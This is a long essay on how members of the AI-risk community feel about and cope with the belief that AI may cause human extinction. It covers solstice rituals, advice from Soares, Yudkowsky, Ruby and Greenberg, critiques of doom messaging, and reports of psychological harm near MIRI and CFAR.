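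Even people who accept the arguments may do nothing. Feelings do not grow with the number of victims. A 1% chance that all eight billion people die has the same expected deaths as the certain death of 80 million, but hardly anyone feels it that way. People also copy those around them, who are mostly carrying on as normal. Others feel the danger fully and conclude, as some people do after a cancer diagnosis, that they can do nothing.

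These obstacles call for different messages. For people who are indifferent to the end of the world, PauseAI recommends making the danger personal by reminding them that their friends and family would die too. The same words could overwhelm someone who already feels helpless, and PauseAI's page ends by telling those readers that they can write a letter, go to a protest, donate or join a group. A speaker can tell the two kinds of listener apart in conversation, but anyone writing publicly online reaches both.

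This account's weakness is that it explains disbelief almost entirely by psychology. Some people do avoid the subject because it frightens them, but others have looked at the arguments and found them unconvincing. A campaigner who treats their disagreement as denial will not answer it. If the student reported him correctly, Vassar made a similar mistake in 2010 when he attributed the audience's reaction to its irrationality.

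### What a writer can truthfully offer

One newcomer to the 2010 discussion asked what good it does for ordinary people to know about the risk. People who learn about global warming can use less energy or vote differently. But a small group of specialists would have to solve the problem of unsafe AI, and "you can give us money" only made the newcomer more suspicious. Someone answered that officials who fund research, investors, military leaders and young people choosing careers could matter a great deal. That is true, but most readers belong to none of these groups. Another commenter expected Congress to handle the subject badly and expected to have little effect on it.

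For most people that left donating. At the end of 2010, SIAI ran the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a fundraising drive in which Tallinn explained that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. A gift of $1,000 would have been 0.8% of the target, so an ordinary donor could make a visible difference to the institute. Whether the institute could make a difference to the risk was another matter. One commenter tried to work it out:

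- Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century.
- Suppose that spending $10 million a year, or $1 billion over the century, would cut that risk by a tenth.
- The chance of extinction then falls by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.

The commenter put the benefit at about a million lives, or $1,000 per life, which would match the best conventional charities. But these assumptions give 6.9 million lives at roughly $145 each, with a world population of about 6.9 billion. The error hardly matters, because nobody had measured either the 1% or the tenth. The sceptic who had asked for the calculation replied that "let's assume X" was exactly what they objected to. One commenter said that donors who doubted SIAI in particular should fund the Future of Humanity Institute if they thought the priority was an academically respectable account of existential risk.

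By 2024, governments and AI companies had publicly acknowledged the danger. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The following May, at a summit in Seoul, OpenAI and fifteen other companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Neither document is legally binding, but a writer in 2026 can make a request that would have sounded absurd in 2010, asking readers to press their representatives for a law that holds companies to limits they have already accepted in principle.

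The two kinds of action have opposite weaknesses. Almost anyone with a little money could make a noticeable contribution to SIAI's budget in 2010, but it was doubtful whether the money would reduce the risk. A binding law or treaty could plausibly reduce it, but one letter or one protester does very little to bring one about. Writers can honestly tell readers that a letter will almost certainly not decide anything alone, and that officials are more likely to act if many people write. PauseAI claims more when it assures readers that such actions have "a real impact", without saying how large it is or how anyone knows.

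Häggström (2024), a mathematician who writes about AI risk, weighed the dangers of writing too optimistically or too pessimistically. Too much optimism may encourage decision-makers to press on recklessly with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may make researchers, politicians and the public give up. The second worry became clearer to him with Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity". Better options for action make people less likely to give up only if they can use them. A lawyer in Washington can do more in 2026 than in 2010, but a nurse in a country with no major AI company may have little to do beyond signing a petition, which takes five minutes and doesn't change what she believes about the risk.

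Writers who follow tcelferact's rule have told her what to do and have nothing more to offer her. XiXiDu had the opposite problem. He could always donate a little more, and that made him miserable. The closest thing to an answer so far is Yudkowsky's 2008 advice to take a few precautions and then stop thinking about the subject. But he did not mean it for people with something to protect, and he did not explain how to stop.

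## The view that people can learn to live with the belief

Since 2008 several members of the community, and eventually Yudkowsky, have described how they live with the belief. They try to change believers' habits and the people they spend time with, without making the message less grim.

### The solstice gatherings

In December 2011 about twenty people from the New York LessWrong group met for dinner, then sang, told stories and recited litanies. Raymond Arnold, who organised the evening, grew up with family Christmas Eves where more than twenty people sang carols for hours. He loved the carols but did not believe the words. He also believed things he found hard to explain without sounding crazy, for example that someone might build an AI that would make itself almost godlike with hardly any warning. He wanted a night when people who shared those beliefs could face them together.

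Arnold chose the solstice because midwinter had once been dangerous. In the story he told, which he called "true enough for our purposes", people who had not stored enough food by the longest night died before spring, and some who had prepared well died too.

The evening moved from light to darkness and back. At the start, candles, oil lamps and lasers lit the room, and people sang silly songs, including parodies of Christmas carols about the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft, a horror writer whose fictional universe is indifferent to humans. As the songs became grimmer, people put out the lights one at a time. They repeated the Litany of Tarski, in which the speaker asks to believe something if it is true and to disbelieve it if it is false, applying it each time to a worse possibility. When a single candle remained, someone read from an essay by Yudkowsky about how love could arise in an unloving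 universe, and then that candle went out too. The songs then turned hopeful. Arnold had written one of them, "Brighter Than Today", to bring the group out of the dark part of the evening.

Someone who dreads the future alone may feel that dread at any hour, while people at a solstice gathering face it at a set time, can see that others share it, and then move on to something else that evening.

Arnold reported in *Designing Ritual* that a few people told him they had nearly cried during the dark part, and that there were not enough uplifting songs afterwards. The guests forgot to turn off some of the lamps, and with too few lights left they had trouble reading the words. Arnold had prepared by studying writings about the cruelty of the universe, spent three weeks "wallowing in existential despair", and could no longer tell which passages were moving. On the night he felt like a performer.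 Everyone he spoke to wanted to do it again, but his anonymous feedback box drew only two comments, one from someone who had not been there.

This shows that people liked the evening, but nobody asked them in February whether they dreaded the future any less. The same evidence also shows how such an evening could do harm, by lowering people's mood without fully restoring it. Arnold's guests waited much less time for the hopeful part than readers of Muehlhauser's serial did, and some still found that part insubstantial.

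One LessWrong reader worried that if the group learned one of its core ideas was wrong after ten years of singing a catchy song about it, some members would want to keep the song for tradition's sake. Arnold answered that his rule required the organisers to reconsider every part of the ceremony each year and change at least one part that nobody had changed before. Someone else objected that rituals work by repetition, so compulsory change would weaken them. In later years Arnold kept the factual claims in the lyrics vague and asked people to decide beforehand, in daylight, whether they agreed with the ideas. The worry is serious for a grim conclusion because a person who has wept over the end of the world among friends may find it harder to lower their estimate of the risk when the evidence changes.

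A defender of the gatherings pointed out that churchgoers are happier than people who don't go to church. But most churchgoers go far more often than once a year, and they usually hear that death is not the end. Happier people may also be more likely to go. Some people cannot bear ritual at all. After the second gathering, a reader who had not attended felt "ick" at the idea of using songs and candlelight to stir emotions, and asked why the group could not just have a party.

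Gretta Duleba, who was a therapist for years before she joined MIRI, gave a speech for one of these solstices that offers more practical help than the songs. Its title, *For every ailment under the sun*, comes from a nursery rhyme whose advice is to look for a remedy if one exists and otherwise to "never mind it". She asked her listeners to sort their worries into things they can and cannot control, and said that for most of them existential risk belongs mostly in the second group.

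She thought people have to grieve and cannot simply stop minding. She described grief as something a person can do deliberately, by letting the pain come, staying with it for a while, putting it aside to do other things, and returning to it later. When she imagines her three children dying young, she can barely breathe. But she has noticed that her body cannot sustain that intensity for long, and when the feeling recedes, she and her children are still there.

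Duleba described at least one way to stop thinking about the danger for a while, which Yudkowsky's 2008 advice did not. She also told her listeners that they could put their effort into something unrelated to the big threats and that this "absolutely still counts". A nurse who has signed the petition and can find nothing else to do about AI might take comfort from that. XiXiDu probably would not, because he could not honestly say that the matter was out of his hands.

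Sorting worries in this way can also go wrong when many people do it at once. Hardly anyone has much control over whether governments sign a treaty, but a few million people acting together may have a lot. If each of them decides that the treaty is beyond their control, nobody writes to their government about it. Duleba encouraged people to act on the threats if they saw a productive way to do so, but her advice was mainly for people who saw none. If it works, it relieves their distress partly by letting them be passive about the risk without guilt.

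### Mood and the state of the world

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued in 2015 that people can know how bad things are without feeling correspondingly bad. He had noticed that many people have what he called a grim-o-meter and turn it up whenever they hear bad news. They become a little grimmer when they might fail a class and grimmer again when they hear about an earthquake in Nepal, and they may feel guilty if they cannot stay grim for long enough. They behave like a film detective who grows grimmer as the danger to a kidnapped child increases and relaxes only when the child is safe.

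Soares thought this was a mistake because moods come in only a few strengths, perhaps seven or at most twelve. The detective can match these to one case, but nobody can match them to a world of billions of people with an astronomically large future at stake. If someone sets the scale to cover everything humanity could lose, their mood will stay at the maximum until humanity is safe. If they set it to the ordinary ups and downs of human affairs, their mood will swing with events such as an economic shock in China, which may have little to do with their day. Soares thought neither would be pleasant or useful.

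He thinks the purpose of grimness is to help people buckle down when their work gets harder, and that it should ease off when they can rest. Someone can draw resolve from the bad things in the world and then have a very pleasant afternoon at a picnic.

The limited number of settings on a grim-o-meter doesn't prove much. Twelve might be the right reading even if the scale stops there, just as a thermometer that goes no higher than 50 degrees should read 50 in a furnace. The argument about usefulness is stronger, because a person whose mood is already as grim as it can be has nothing in reserve when a task does call for grim determination.

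Older advice on LessWrong seems to rule out being happy while expecting a catastrophe. In *Feeling Rational*, from April 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that an emotion is rational if it comes from true beliefs and irrational if it rests on mistaken ones. By this standard even calm can be irrational, as when a hot iron is approaching your face and you are calm because you think it is cool. When something terrible happens, he wrote, he does not run from his sadness by looking for false consolations. The LessWrong Wiki's *Emotion* page advises readers to "seek to feel fully that emotion which fits the facts". For someone who expects everyone to die within twenty years, that emotion is presumably terror or grief.

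*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a short reply to Yudkowsky, argues that beliefs do not settle what anyone should feel, since no theorem of probability implies that a person should be sad when their expected utility falls. On this view, feelings can be rational only in the sense that they help people get what they want. Sadness about a high chance of doom can make people worse at reducing that chance, and can tempt them to persuade themselves that it is low. A commenter answered that avoiding sadness has the same danger, because people who do not want to be sad may avoid finding out how high the probability is, and then work on things that do not reduce it.

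Soares and the younger Yudkowsky disagree less than it appears. Yudkowsky judges a feeling by whether the belief behind it is true, and Soares did not ask anyone to change a belief. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% both before and after the picnic has not deceived themselves, but if their estimate has slipped to 5% without any new evidence, the pleasant afternoon has made it less accurate. The two still disagree about how much of the time people should spend feeling the emotion that fits the facts. In 2022 another MIRI colleague wrote that each piece of advice is good for some people and risky when taken too far. He recommended trying different attitudes and keeping whichever worked.

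### Deciding to stay sane

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. He usually tells them that he remembers it is not about him and that he greatly dislikes drama. In December 2025, at Arnold's request, he gave LessWrong readers a longer answer in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, where he described three methods and predicted that almost nobody would be able to copy them.

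One of Yudkowsky's ways to stay sane is to treat going mad at the end of the world as a cliché. A hack writer may have a character behave wildly in an apocalypse to add drama, although it does the character no good. Yudkowsky thinks of himself as the author of his own life and refuses to write himself that way. He began doing this at about nine, when he decided not to turn into Raistlin Majere, a brilliant and bitter wizard in a series of fantasy novels.

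Yudkowsky also tries not to make the catastrophe about himself. Many years ago he met someone who expected to build a machine with general intelligence and who, after they talked, began to agonise over having almost destroyed the world. This person had been nowhere near success, but Yudkowsky thought the agonising would have been a mistake even if the danger had been real, because the near-destruction of the world would have mattered far more than one person's guilt. After his own early attempt to speed up AI, he worked out what he had done wrong and changed how he thought, but he did not put his regret at the centre of his life.

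This could help people who keep asking what the risk implies about them, such as whether they are good enough or guilty enough. It helps XiXiDu less, because someone who thinks only about what the world needs, and not about himself, will still find that it needs more than he can give.

The remaining method is to decide to stay sane, which Yudkowsky explained with a trick for getting out of bed. He looks for the picture in his mind of what his body is about to do and replaces it with one of himself getting up. A few seconds later, he gets up. He argued that the picture feels like a prediction but is a plan, because it serves to control his movements, so he can change it without lying to himself. In the same way, he does not let his mind store a picture of himself falling apart when the news gets worse. He thinks that people who keep telling themselves it would be natural to go insane may go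 insane because they expect to.

Yudkowsky was anxious that readers not confuse this with believing something because the belief is useful, which he considers a serious error. Suppose someone has got up on time on half of past mornings. If they talk themselves into being 95% sure that they will get up on time today, their record does not support that belief, even if the confidence gets them out of bed. If they only make a plan to get up, they can still judge their chances by their record and by how well such plans have worked before. Yudkowsky admitted that people who talk themselves into things sometimes get results too. The distinction is a good one, though it must be hard to apply if plans and predictions feel alike. Offering the person a bet might help to tell them apart, because someone who has only made a plan has no reason to accept bad odds.

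He thought the method had limits. Suffering might be as direct as the pain of touching a hot stove, which hurts whatever the person expects. He also thought medication would probably be easier and more effective than clearer thinking for someone whose brain is short of a neurotransmitter. So the method is for foolish or dramatic behaviour that people fall into because they expect it of themselves, and it has little to offer someone who behaves sensibly but feels terrible.

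One commenter was in that position, with no plans to go insane but "pretty anxious about everyone dying". The commenter used to read *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, before bed and could not sleep. They stopped only after a girlfriend suggested that the book might be the reason, and then slept fine again. When someone asked, the commenter said they had not gone on to read it during the day. They could not see anything in Yudkowsky's essay that would have helped.

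Another commenter, whom a later reply identifies as Kaj Sotala, objected that Yudkowsky seemed to assume people going mad would see that it was obviously stupid and could then choose not to. Sotala thought the end of the world would be so unlike anything people had prepared for that they would not know what a sane response was. For example, someone who finds meaning in expecting to leave a mark on the world would not know what to do if the world were going to end. They would need to know what to do as well as what to avoid.

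The reply was a "base plan" of "Stay still, die quietly", to be followed unless one thinks of something better. This doesn't answer Sotala, who was asking how to find something better, though it makes sense as a minimum because a person who sits still won't do anything reckless. Someone who never gets past the base plan is calm and completely passive. Other commenters made more useful suggestions. One would devote a fixed share of their effort to saving the world. Another recommended caring about contributing to something larger than oneself, which a person can do today whether or not anyone is around to remember it.

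Yudkowsky expected his methods to help very few people. He had practised these mental moves for so long that he hardly noticed them, and he told readers to stop looking for them if they could not find them in their own minds. He hoped readers would at least treat sanity as a skill and find their own ways to practise it. Arnold, who had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk, thanked him and said it had helped to be reminded that he could just choose not to be. Another commenter had once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later she thanked him for helping to cure her. He expected such advice to be useless to more than 95% of people in her position. He told the story in Yudkowsky's defence, but testimonials can make advice seem more effective than it is, because the people it did not help have no reason to write in.

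### Looking and looking away

The LessWrong user Ruby wrote a short guide to confronting doom in April 2022, after events that made many people much more pessimistic. By 2025 he had become a father and thought it was not enough. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he compared his situation to having a terminally ill loved one with an uncertain but small number of years to live, except that everyone is the patient, including himself and his daughter.

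Ruby refuses to believe anything more comforting than the evidence supports or to avoid the subject. He asked whether people who never think about a danger are any better off than people who do not believe in it. He counts two ways of changing an unpleasant feeling as legitimate: making one's beliefs more accurate and changing the world. He rejects self-deception and any distraction that makes a person worse at dealing with the cause of the feeling.

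Ruby's method for handling the feelings that remain is to stop fighting them. He accepts the emotion but not the situation, which he still wants to change. He holds that almost any emotion is tolerable and that people can have several at once, so he goes on eating good meals and playing with his child while feeling sad about the future. The sadness is more likely to fade into the background for a while when he does not struggle against it. He then pursues whatever good things remain, just as someone who had lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would not burn the last thousand.

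He admits he may look at the danger too much, but he thinks most people look at it far too little, and he would rather err in the other direction, even if it hurts him a bit. He also warns that depressed people tend to make gloomier predictions about everything. If that is right, distress can raise someone's estimate of the risk, which can then deepen the distress.

Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Feelings about the end of the world*, started from a similar position but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. She too is a parent, and she finds it unbearable that her son might not grow up. She was badly upset when a friend's spouse had an illness with a 1% chance of killing them, and she is less than 99% confident that humanity will survive the arrival of transformative AI. She tries to understand how the future might go and how likely each possibility is, but she is wary of dwelling on her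 feelings about it because she fears that if she looks too hard, "I'll break." She compares this approach to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of staring at it. She reminds herself that her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness.

Hutchinson's approach passes most of Ruby's test. She has not lowered her estimate, and she still studies the dangers, so looking away from her grief does not obviously make her worse at dealing with its cause. Ruby allowed for something like this in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, when he commented on a writer called Sarah. She can bear, for minutes or hours at a time, to live as though AI will soon transform everything, and then she pulls back as if from ice water. Ruby thought it was good to put the feelings aside for a while but bad to try to avoid them altogether.

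Ruby and Hutchinson still disagree about whether the grief is safe to feel. Ruby has tried feeling it and says it is safe. Hutchinson has not tried, and says she does not know whether her caution is realistic or paranoid. Duleba's experience with the same fear supports Ruby's view, but Duleba had years of practice as a therapist. Someone in Hutchinson's position has little to gain from testing this alone, especially if she can already work and enjoy her son's company.

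Hutchinson also collected other people's reactions, so that readers would feel less alone with theirs. One friend compared his life to crossing a very high glass bridge, mostly looking ahead and sometimes looking down. Another person was depressed for a couple of months when AI progressed faster than they had expected. A friend who thinks doom is likely and close stays calm by thinking in terms of "we will win". By Yudkowsky's standard, this is fine if she means it as a plan, but she is deceiving herself if she has come to believe it in order to stay calm.

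### Fear as an alarm, and what therapists have tested

In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, Rodriguez (2026) asked Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, how much anxiety would be in proportion to problems as big as human extinction. Greenberg replied that fear is useful in an emergency because it prepares the body for drastic action, but that people who stay in that state for months damage their health, judgement and even digestion. An athlete who cared only about winning at the Olympics would still rest, because training at full effort all the time leads to injury.

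Rodriguez said that part of her still felt that being terrified was the correct response. Greenberg asked her where she would set a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. She said she would turn it far down, but not to zero. Rodriguez had been judging how afraid to be by how much fear the danger seemed to deserve, and the exercise had her consider how much fear would help.

The comparison with athletes, like the replies to XiXiDu in 2011, justifies only as much rest as improves people's performance. Greenberg gives a better answer elsewhere in the interview. He thinks people value several things for their own sake and should balance them rather than make them all serve one moral goal. On that view, people don't have to justify an evening with friends by its benefit to that goal. A strict utilitarian would disagree on ethical grounds.

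Greenberg was also sceptical of a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which an anxious person weighs the evidence for and against their fear. It works well for someone who thinks a friend dislikes them because of an unanswered text, but people who work on existential risk have usually weighed the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. This is true of many, but a reader who has accepted someone else's frightening estimate without examining it might gain a lot from the exercise.

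Greenberg had more hope for exposure, the principle that people become less afraid of things they repeatedly face, but he warned that it can fail. A friend of his flies regularly and is still just as frightened. The friend keeps checking the weather before each flight and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns that flying is safe only for people who check the weather constantly. Greenberg thinks that people who follow every item of AI news are doing much the same thing, and he suggests choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. As Rodriguez pointed out, existential risk is a real danger, unlike flying, so exposure cannot teach people that the danger is imaginary. It might still teach them that they can survive the feeling, as Duleba and Ruby say they have learned, and that checking the news again does not protect them.

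Psychologists have run many randomised trials of exposure therapy for anxiety disorders, and of acceptance and commitment therapy for depression, anxiety and chronic pain. Acceptance and commitment therapy teaches people to make room for painful feelings while pursuing what they value, and Ruby's guide is his own version of it. The therapy's use for chronic pain is encouraging here, because those patients also have a problem that is real and may not go away. But none of these writers cites a trial with people who expect a global catastrophe, and Ruby says he never found a source that explained the approach the way he now uses it. A doctoral student in clinical psychology, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, recommended self-compassion exercises for similar reasons. They do not depend on the worry being exaggerated, and they can work even if the person cannot change the situation.

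The evidence that the solstice, the grim-o-meter and Yudkowsky's three methods work is testimony. A researcher could test the solstice fairly easily by asking attendees, and similar people who stayed at home, about their dread a month before the gathering and a month after it. A method that most people cannot perform, according to its inventor, would be harder to test.

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk and other large problems. Most found the work psychologically hard, and some said they had become less anxious once they started doing something concrete. If action relieves anxiety, it would help with both distress and passivity. But the survey cannot show that action relieves anxiety, because people may also start work when their anxiety has begun to lift.

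## The view that distress counts against the message or the community

Ruby, Duleba and the others who wrote about living with the grim conclusion assumed it was true and tried to make it bearable. Critics question whether people should spread it at all. Some argue that the ideas harm certain readers even if they are true. Others argue that the organisations spreading them have reason to exaggerate, or that many believers were already frightened before they heard about AI. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

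### Ideas that injure some readers

In the 2011 thread where XiXiDu said the site had made him sad, a comment compared rationality to a parasite that hijacks its host. David Gerard, a commenter who also wrote for the sceptical website RationalWiki, thought this might be evidence that LessWrong's whole way of thinking was a "memetic basilisk". A basilisk is a mythical beast that kills anyone who looks at it, and a memetic one would be an idea that harms people who understand it. He also mentioned what he called "Roko's meltdown".

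In July 2010 Roko, the user who later left the site because of abuse, posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. If the argument were right, reading it would endanger people who would otherwise have been safe. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it. Few people accept the argument, which requires a machine to gain something by punishing people for what they did before it existed. But it upset some readers, and Gerard suspected that it did so only because they had already absorbed the site's other ideas.

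Roko's own misery seems to have had more ordinary causes. In *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong discussion from December 2010, a commenter who appears to be Roko wrote that he had spent five years on the subject, including time at SIAI and Oxford, and that what he had learned was not worth it. He wrote that most people were selfish and would "shoot the messenger", that anyone who tried to help would bear the whole burden and almost certainly fail, and that the future was "an impending train wreck". He did not say that he was afraid of a vengeful machine. One reader told him he sounded depressed, and another said the train was still worth saving and offered him a hug. People in other failing causes feel the same despair, so his case is weak evidence that LessWrong's ideas are especially harmful.

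The deleted post is also a poor guide to the effect of grim conclusions in general. One commenter thought the banned material might give people nightmares but that the ordinary message about existential risk was different. Another was not frightened at all by the prospect of a "quick painless death in 50 years". The ban did not work very well either. At least one person in the December discussion found that a comment mentioning the post had vanished without notice, although the comment had asked for a warning if it went too far. Readers who suspect the site of hiding things because of such deletions have less reason to believe its reassurances.

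A more modest claim in the 2011 thread was that powerful reasoning tools have nasty side effects in "a not-too-sane mind". Someone else said that rationality helps some depressed people and makes others worse. The thread supports this, since one reader credited LessWrong with getting them to seek help for mental illness. But nobody could think of a reliable way to identify vulnerable readers or keep the material from them. In private, one commenter would tell people there was something he was reluctant to say and let them choose whether to hear it. If he thought someone was in no state to choose, he kept quiet. He pointed out that a writer on a public forum can't do this. A warning at the top of a post is about as close as a writer can get.

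The harm has no bearing on whether a catastrophe is likely. A correct cancer diagnosis can also drive a patient to despair. But one participant suggested checking whether there was "something a little askew about the truth we're offering", which was a good suggestion for part of what XiXiDu believed. He was following a rule about how to live as well as a forecast, and the replies to him had already explained why a rule that makes people wretched and less effective is probably wrong. Gerard's worry is therefore a real objection to that rule of unlimited duty, even if the chance of extinction is very high.

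### Organisations founded by the most alarmed

Around 2010 Tim Tyler, a LessWrong commenter with an interest in machine intelligence, argued that people should expect organisations like SIAI to overstate the danger, for four reasons:

1. The people who found an organisation to prevent doom are those with the highest estimates of its probability.
2. Once it exists, it tries to grow, as most organisations do.
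3. Donors give more when they think the danger is greater.
4. So the organisation promotes high estimates.

Tyler concluded that such organisations are very bad sources of information about the size of the risk. He did not deny that they might help to save the world, though he thought they might also be ineffectual or cause despair. He added that warnings spread among individuals in a similar way, without anyone having to lie. Someone who warns others feels good, and the listeners are grateful and go on to warn people too.

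A defender replied that SIAI was a terrible way to make money, and bet that some charity for saving earthworms raised more. Someone looked this up and found that Buglife, a conservation charity for insects and other invertebrates, had about $863,000. Another commenter put SIAI's 2008 budget at about $500,000. The comparison is a good answer to the charge of greed, but Tyler's argument does not depend on greed. He would expect to find a small group of sincerely frightened people.

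Bayes' theorem shows how much the argument implies. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and then learns that an organisation exists to prevent it and that everyone there is terrified. If the catastrophe is coming, such an organisation will almost certainly exist, say with probability 0.95. If it is not coming, one will probably exist anyway, say with probability 0.80, because in a large population somebody always has a very high estimate. The reader's new estimate should be

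(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.117

or a little under 12%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the staff's alarm is nearly worthless as evidence in either direction. A reader who had gone from 10% to 50% because the staff were so worried should go back to about 12%. Tyler's argument gives them no reason to go to zero.

One of his opponents made the same point without the arithmetic, replying that an idea can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth and still be true. Tyler answered that people have predicted doom since ancient times and have always been wrong, which he considered relevant evidence. It is relevant, particularly to predictions that name a year. But nobody would survive a correct prediction of human extinction, so any civilisation that checks its record will find only failed ones, however much danger it is in.

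Readers can respond to Tyler by giving little weight to the number an organisation announces and more to reasons that outsiders can check. The five MIRI researchers whose estimates in 2021 ran from 66% to 98% had chosen to work there, and people with an estimate of 1% would mostly have worked elsewhere. The same selection happens in open discussion, because someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred thousand has little reason to join. An EA Forum commenter noticed that hardly anyone offers an estimate of 0.1% or 0.001%, and suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule it out.

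Agreement within the community is also weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023) draws on a study of where AI safety funding went to describe the field as a series of tightly networked communities. In its example, someone reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, looks for like-minded people and finds them on the community's web forums. People who reach the grim conclusion this way have not reached it independently.

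Outsiders have since reached a similar view. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A LessWrong commenter thought this showed that the worry isn't limited to cranks. It does, but the signatories did not give a probability, so the statement doesn't help readers decide whether the risk is closer to 2% or 90%.

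### A fear that came before the belief

In 2012 Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning skills in workshops. He left in 2018. In his LessWrong profile, he writes that in 2020 he realised he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and that he did his best to quit.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine recalls his parents telling him that every generation has its own terror about the end of the world. His father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto it. Valentine suspected that the terror begins earlier, with the pain of an infant whom nobody holds, before it has any idea of a mother or even of time. That pain may later colour how the adult sees everything. The frightened part still wants to be held, but it can cry only by describing the world as horrifying. When other people agree,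 this feels a little like being heard. But the frightened part is still not comforted, so it cries louder, and he thought a group of such people would gradually agree that things are worse and worse.

Valentine said he was not sure this was happening on LessWrong and did not insist on the details. He thought the concern about AI was real, but he saw that as part of the difficulty, because people can point to a real problem to dismiss any question about their feelings. He compared them to someone having a panic attack in a burning building. More proof of the fire does not show that the person isn't panicking, and the panic makes it harder to get out.

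At a retreat in about 2015, Valentine was explaining that humanity was ignoring its real problems. A facilitator said he didn't follow all of it, but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying. He felt better without having learned anything about existential risk, which suggests that some of his distress had never been about the risk. One case can't show how much of other people's distress is like that.

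In mid-2025, Valentine proposed a test in which readers would wait until January 2028 and reconsider the focus on doom if the situation still felt basically the same, with dread still rising and no actual doom. He chose the date because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. He called the plan a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price.

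Commenters objected to the date. One said that most people they knew with fairly short forecasts expected transformative AI between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Another said that an uneventful 2028 would suggest superintelligence was further off, but would be hardly any evidence about how dangerous it would be when it came. By late 2026 AI has changed so much that January 2028 is unlikely to feel like mid-2025. If it does not, Valentine's condition will not be met, and nobody will have learned whether fear was distorting the forecasts.

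Valentine granted some of this and asked what people could observe instead. If fear biases a group towards pessimism, its dates for catastrophe should keep proving too early, though he thought this would be a slow and noisy test. The discussion contains a little evidence on both sides. A writer of *AI 2027* said that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that his forecasts had lengthened by about a year over the past year. But a participant said it was nice that forecasts were lengthening again, because they had not been from 2020 to 2024. A group that was only raising false alarms would not have spent four years finding that progress was faster than it expected.

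One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested looking at what people talk about. Forecasts of when AI will arrive matter to strategy, but this commenter thought they mattered much more to people drawn to stories of doom, so a community that discusses dates more than their usefulness warrants may be doing so for emotional reasons. Another commenter saw no reason to blame trauma in particular, even if the forecasts turned out to be distorted. A third thought doom before 2030 was quite plausible but did not feel especially scared. This commenter kept starting to relax, but then an AI company would announce something and they would have to check whether relaxing had been a mistake. Valentine's theory is hard to refute with such reports, and also hard to support, because he thinks people with the buried fear cannot see it in themselves.

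The most useful suggestion came from a commenter who proposed measuring how people feel, using either the PANAS, a short standard mood questionnaire, or heart rate and its variability, which most smartwatches record. Researchers could test whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the risk from AI and better after they stop believing in it. They could also ask believers to take up exercise or meditation, and see whether this improved their mood and whether it made them less likely to believe in the risk. Valentine loved the idea but said he was poorly suited to carry it out.

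These studies would test different claims. If people feel worse after becoming convinced, the belief may be causing the distress, which nearly everyone in this dispute would accept. Valentine claims that distress causes the belief, and only the exercise or meditation study could test that. Researchers would have to randomly assign believers to start exercising or meditating now or later, and ask everyone for their probability of catastrophe before and after. If those who started felt much better but their estimates did not change, fear was probably not keeping the estimates high. If their estimates fell from 40% to 25% while the others stayed at 40%, then mood accounted for some of the original estimate. The lower estimate would not necessarily be more accurate, since cheerful people can be too optimistic.

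A commenter also objected that Valentine had framed the choice as one between a world hurtling towards doom and a world where people only feel that it is, when terror and doom can occur together or separately. In this commenter's view, if terror has made some arguments unreliable, people should become less certain but still prepare for a danger that many put at 5–20% within ten years.

Several people agreed with Valentine about the dread and saw no reason to wait until 2028 to deal with it. One had taken about a decade to get through despair over existential risk and over failing to meet their own moral standards. That person had become happier and more productive without having to decide that the risk was unreal.

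### Harm within the community

In *The Rationality Trap* (2025), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes a computer scientist who joined MIRI as a research fellow in 2015 and had a psychotic break two years later. The scientist came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed much of the world with "demonic powers". She published an account on LessWrong in 2021, and other testimonies followed. The reference site Longterm Wiki, in its summary of Weiss-Blatt's essay, lists several psychotic episodes among people close to MIRI and CFAR and at least two suicides. It also mentions confrontational "debugging" sessions, experiments with psychedelic drugs and the isolation of outsiders, whom members called "normies".

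Huet (2023) had already reported on this community in *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, which Bloomberg Businessweek introduced with the words "zealotry" and "alleged abuse". Weiss-Blatt cites Bloomberg's reporting as evidence that the harm goes beyond isolated incidents, so the two sources are not independent. The researcher's account is first-hand, and there is no good reason to doubt that she and others became seriously ill.

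It is much harder to say why, because the summary alone includes several possible causes besides the belief that AI may kill everyone, such as the drugs and the confrontational sessions. Psychosis also often begins in early adulthood, when many people join such communities. The content of a delusion does little to identify its cause. People tend to build delusions out of whatever surrounds them, so someone who works on preventing the end of the world may come to believe that she has caused it, whatever made her ill.

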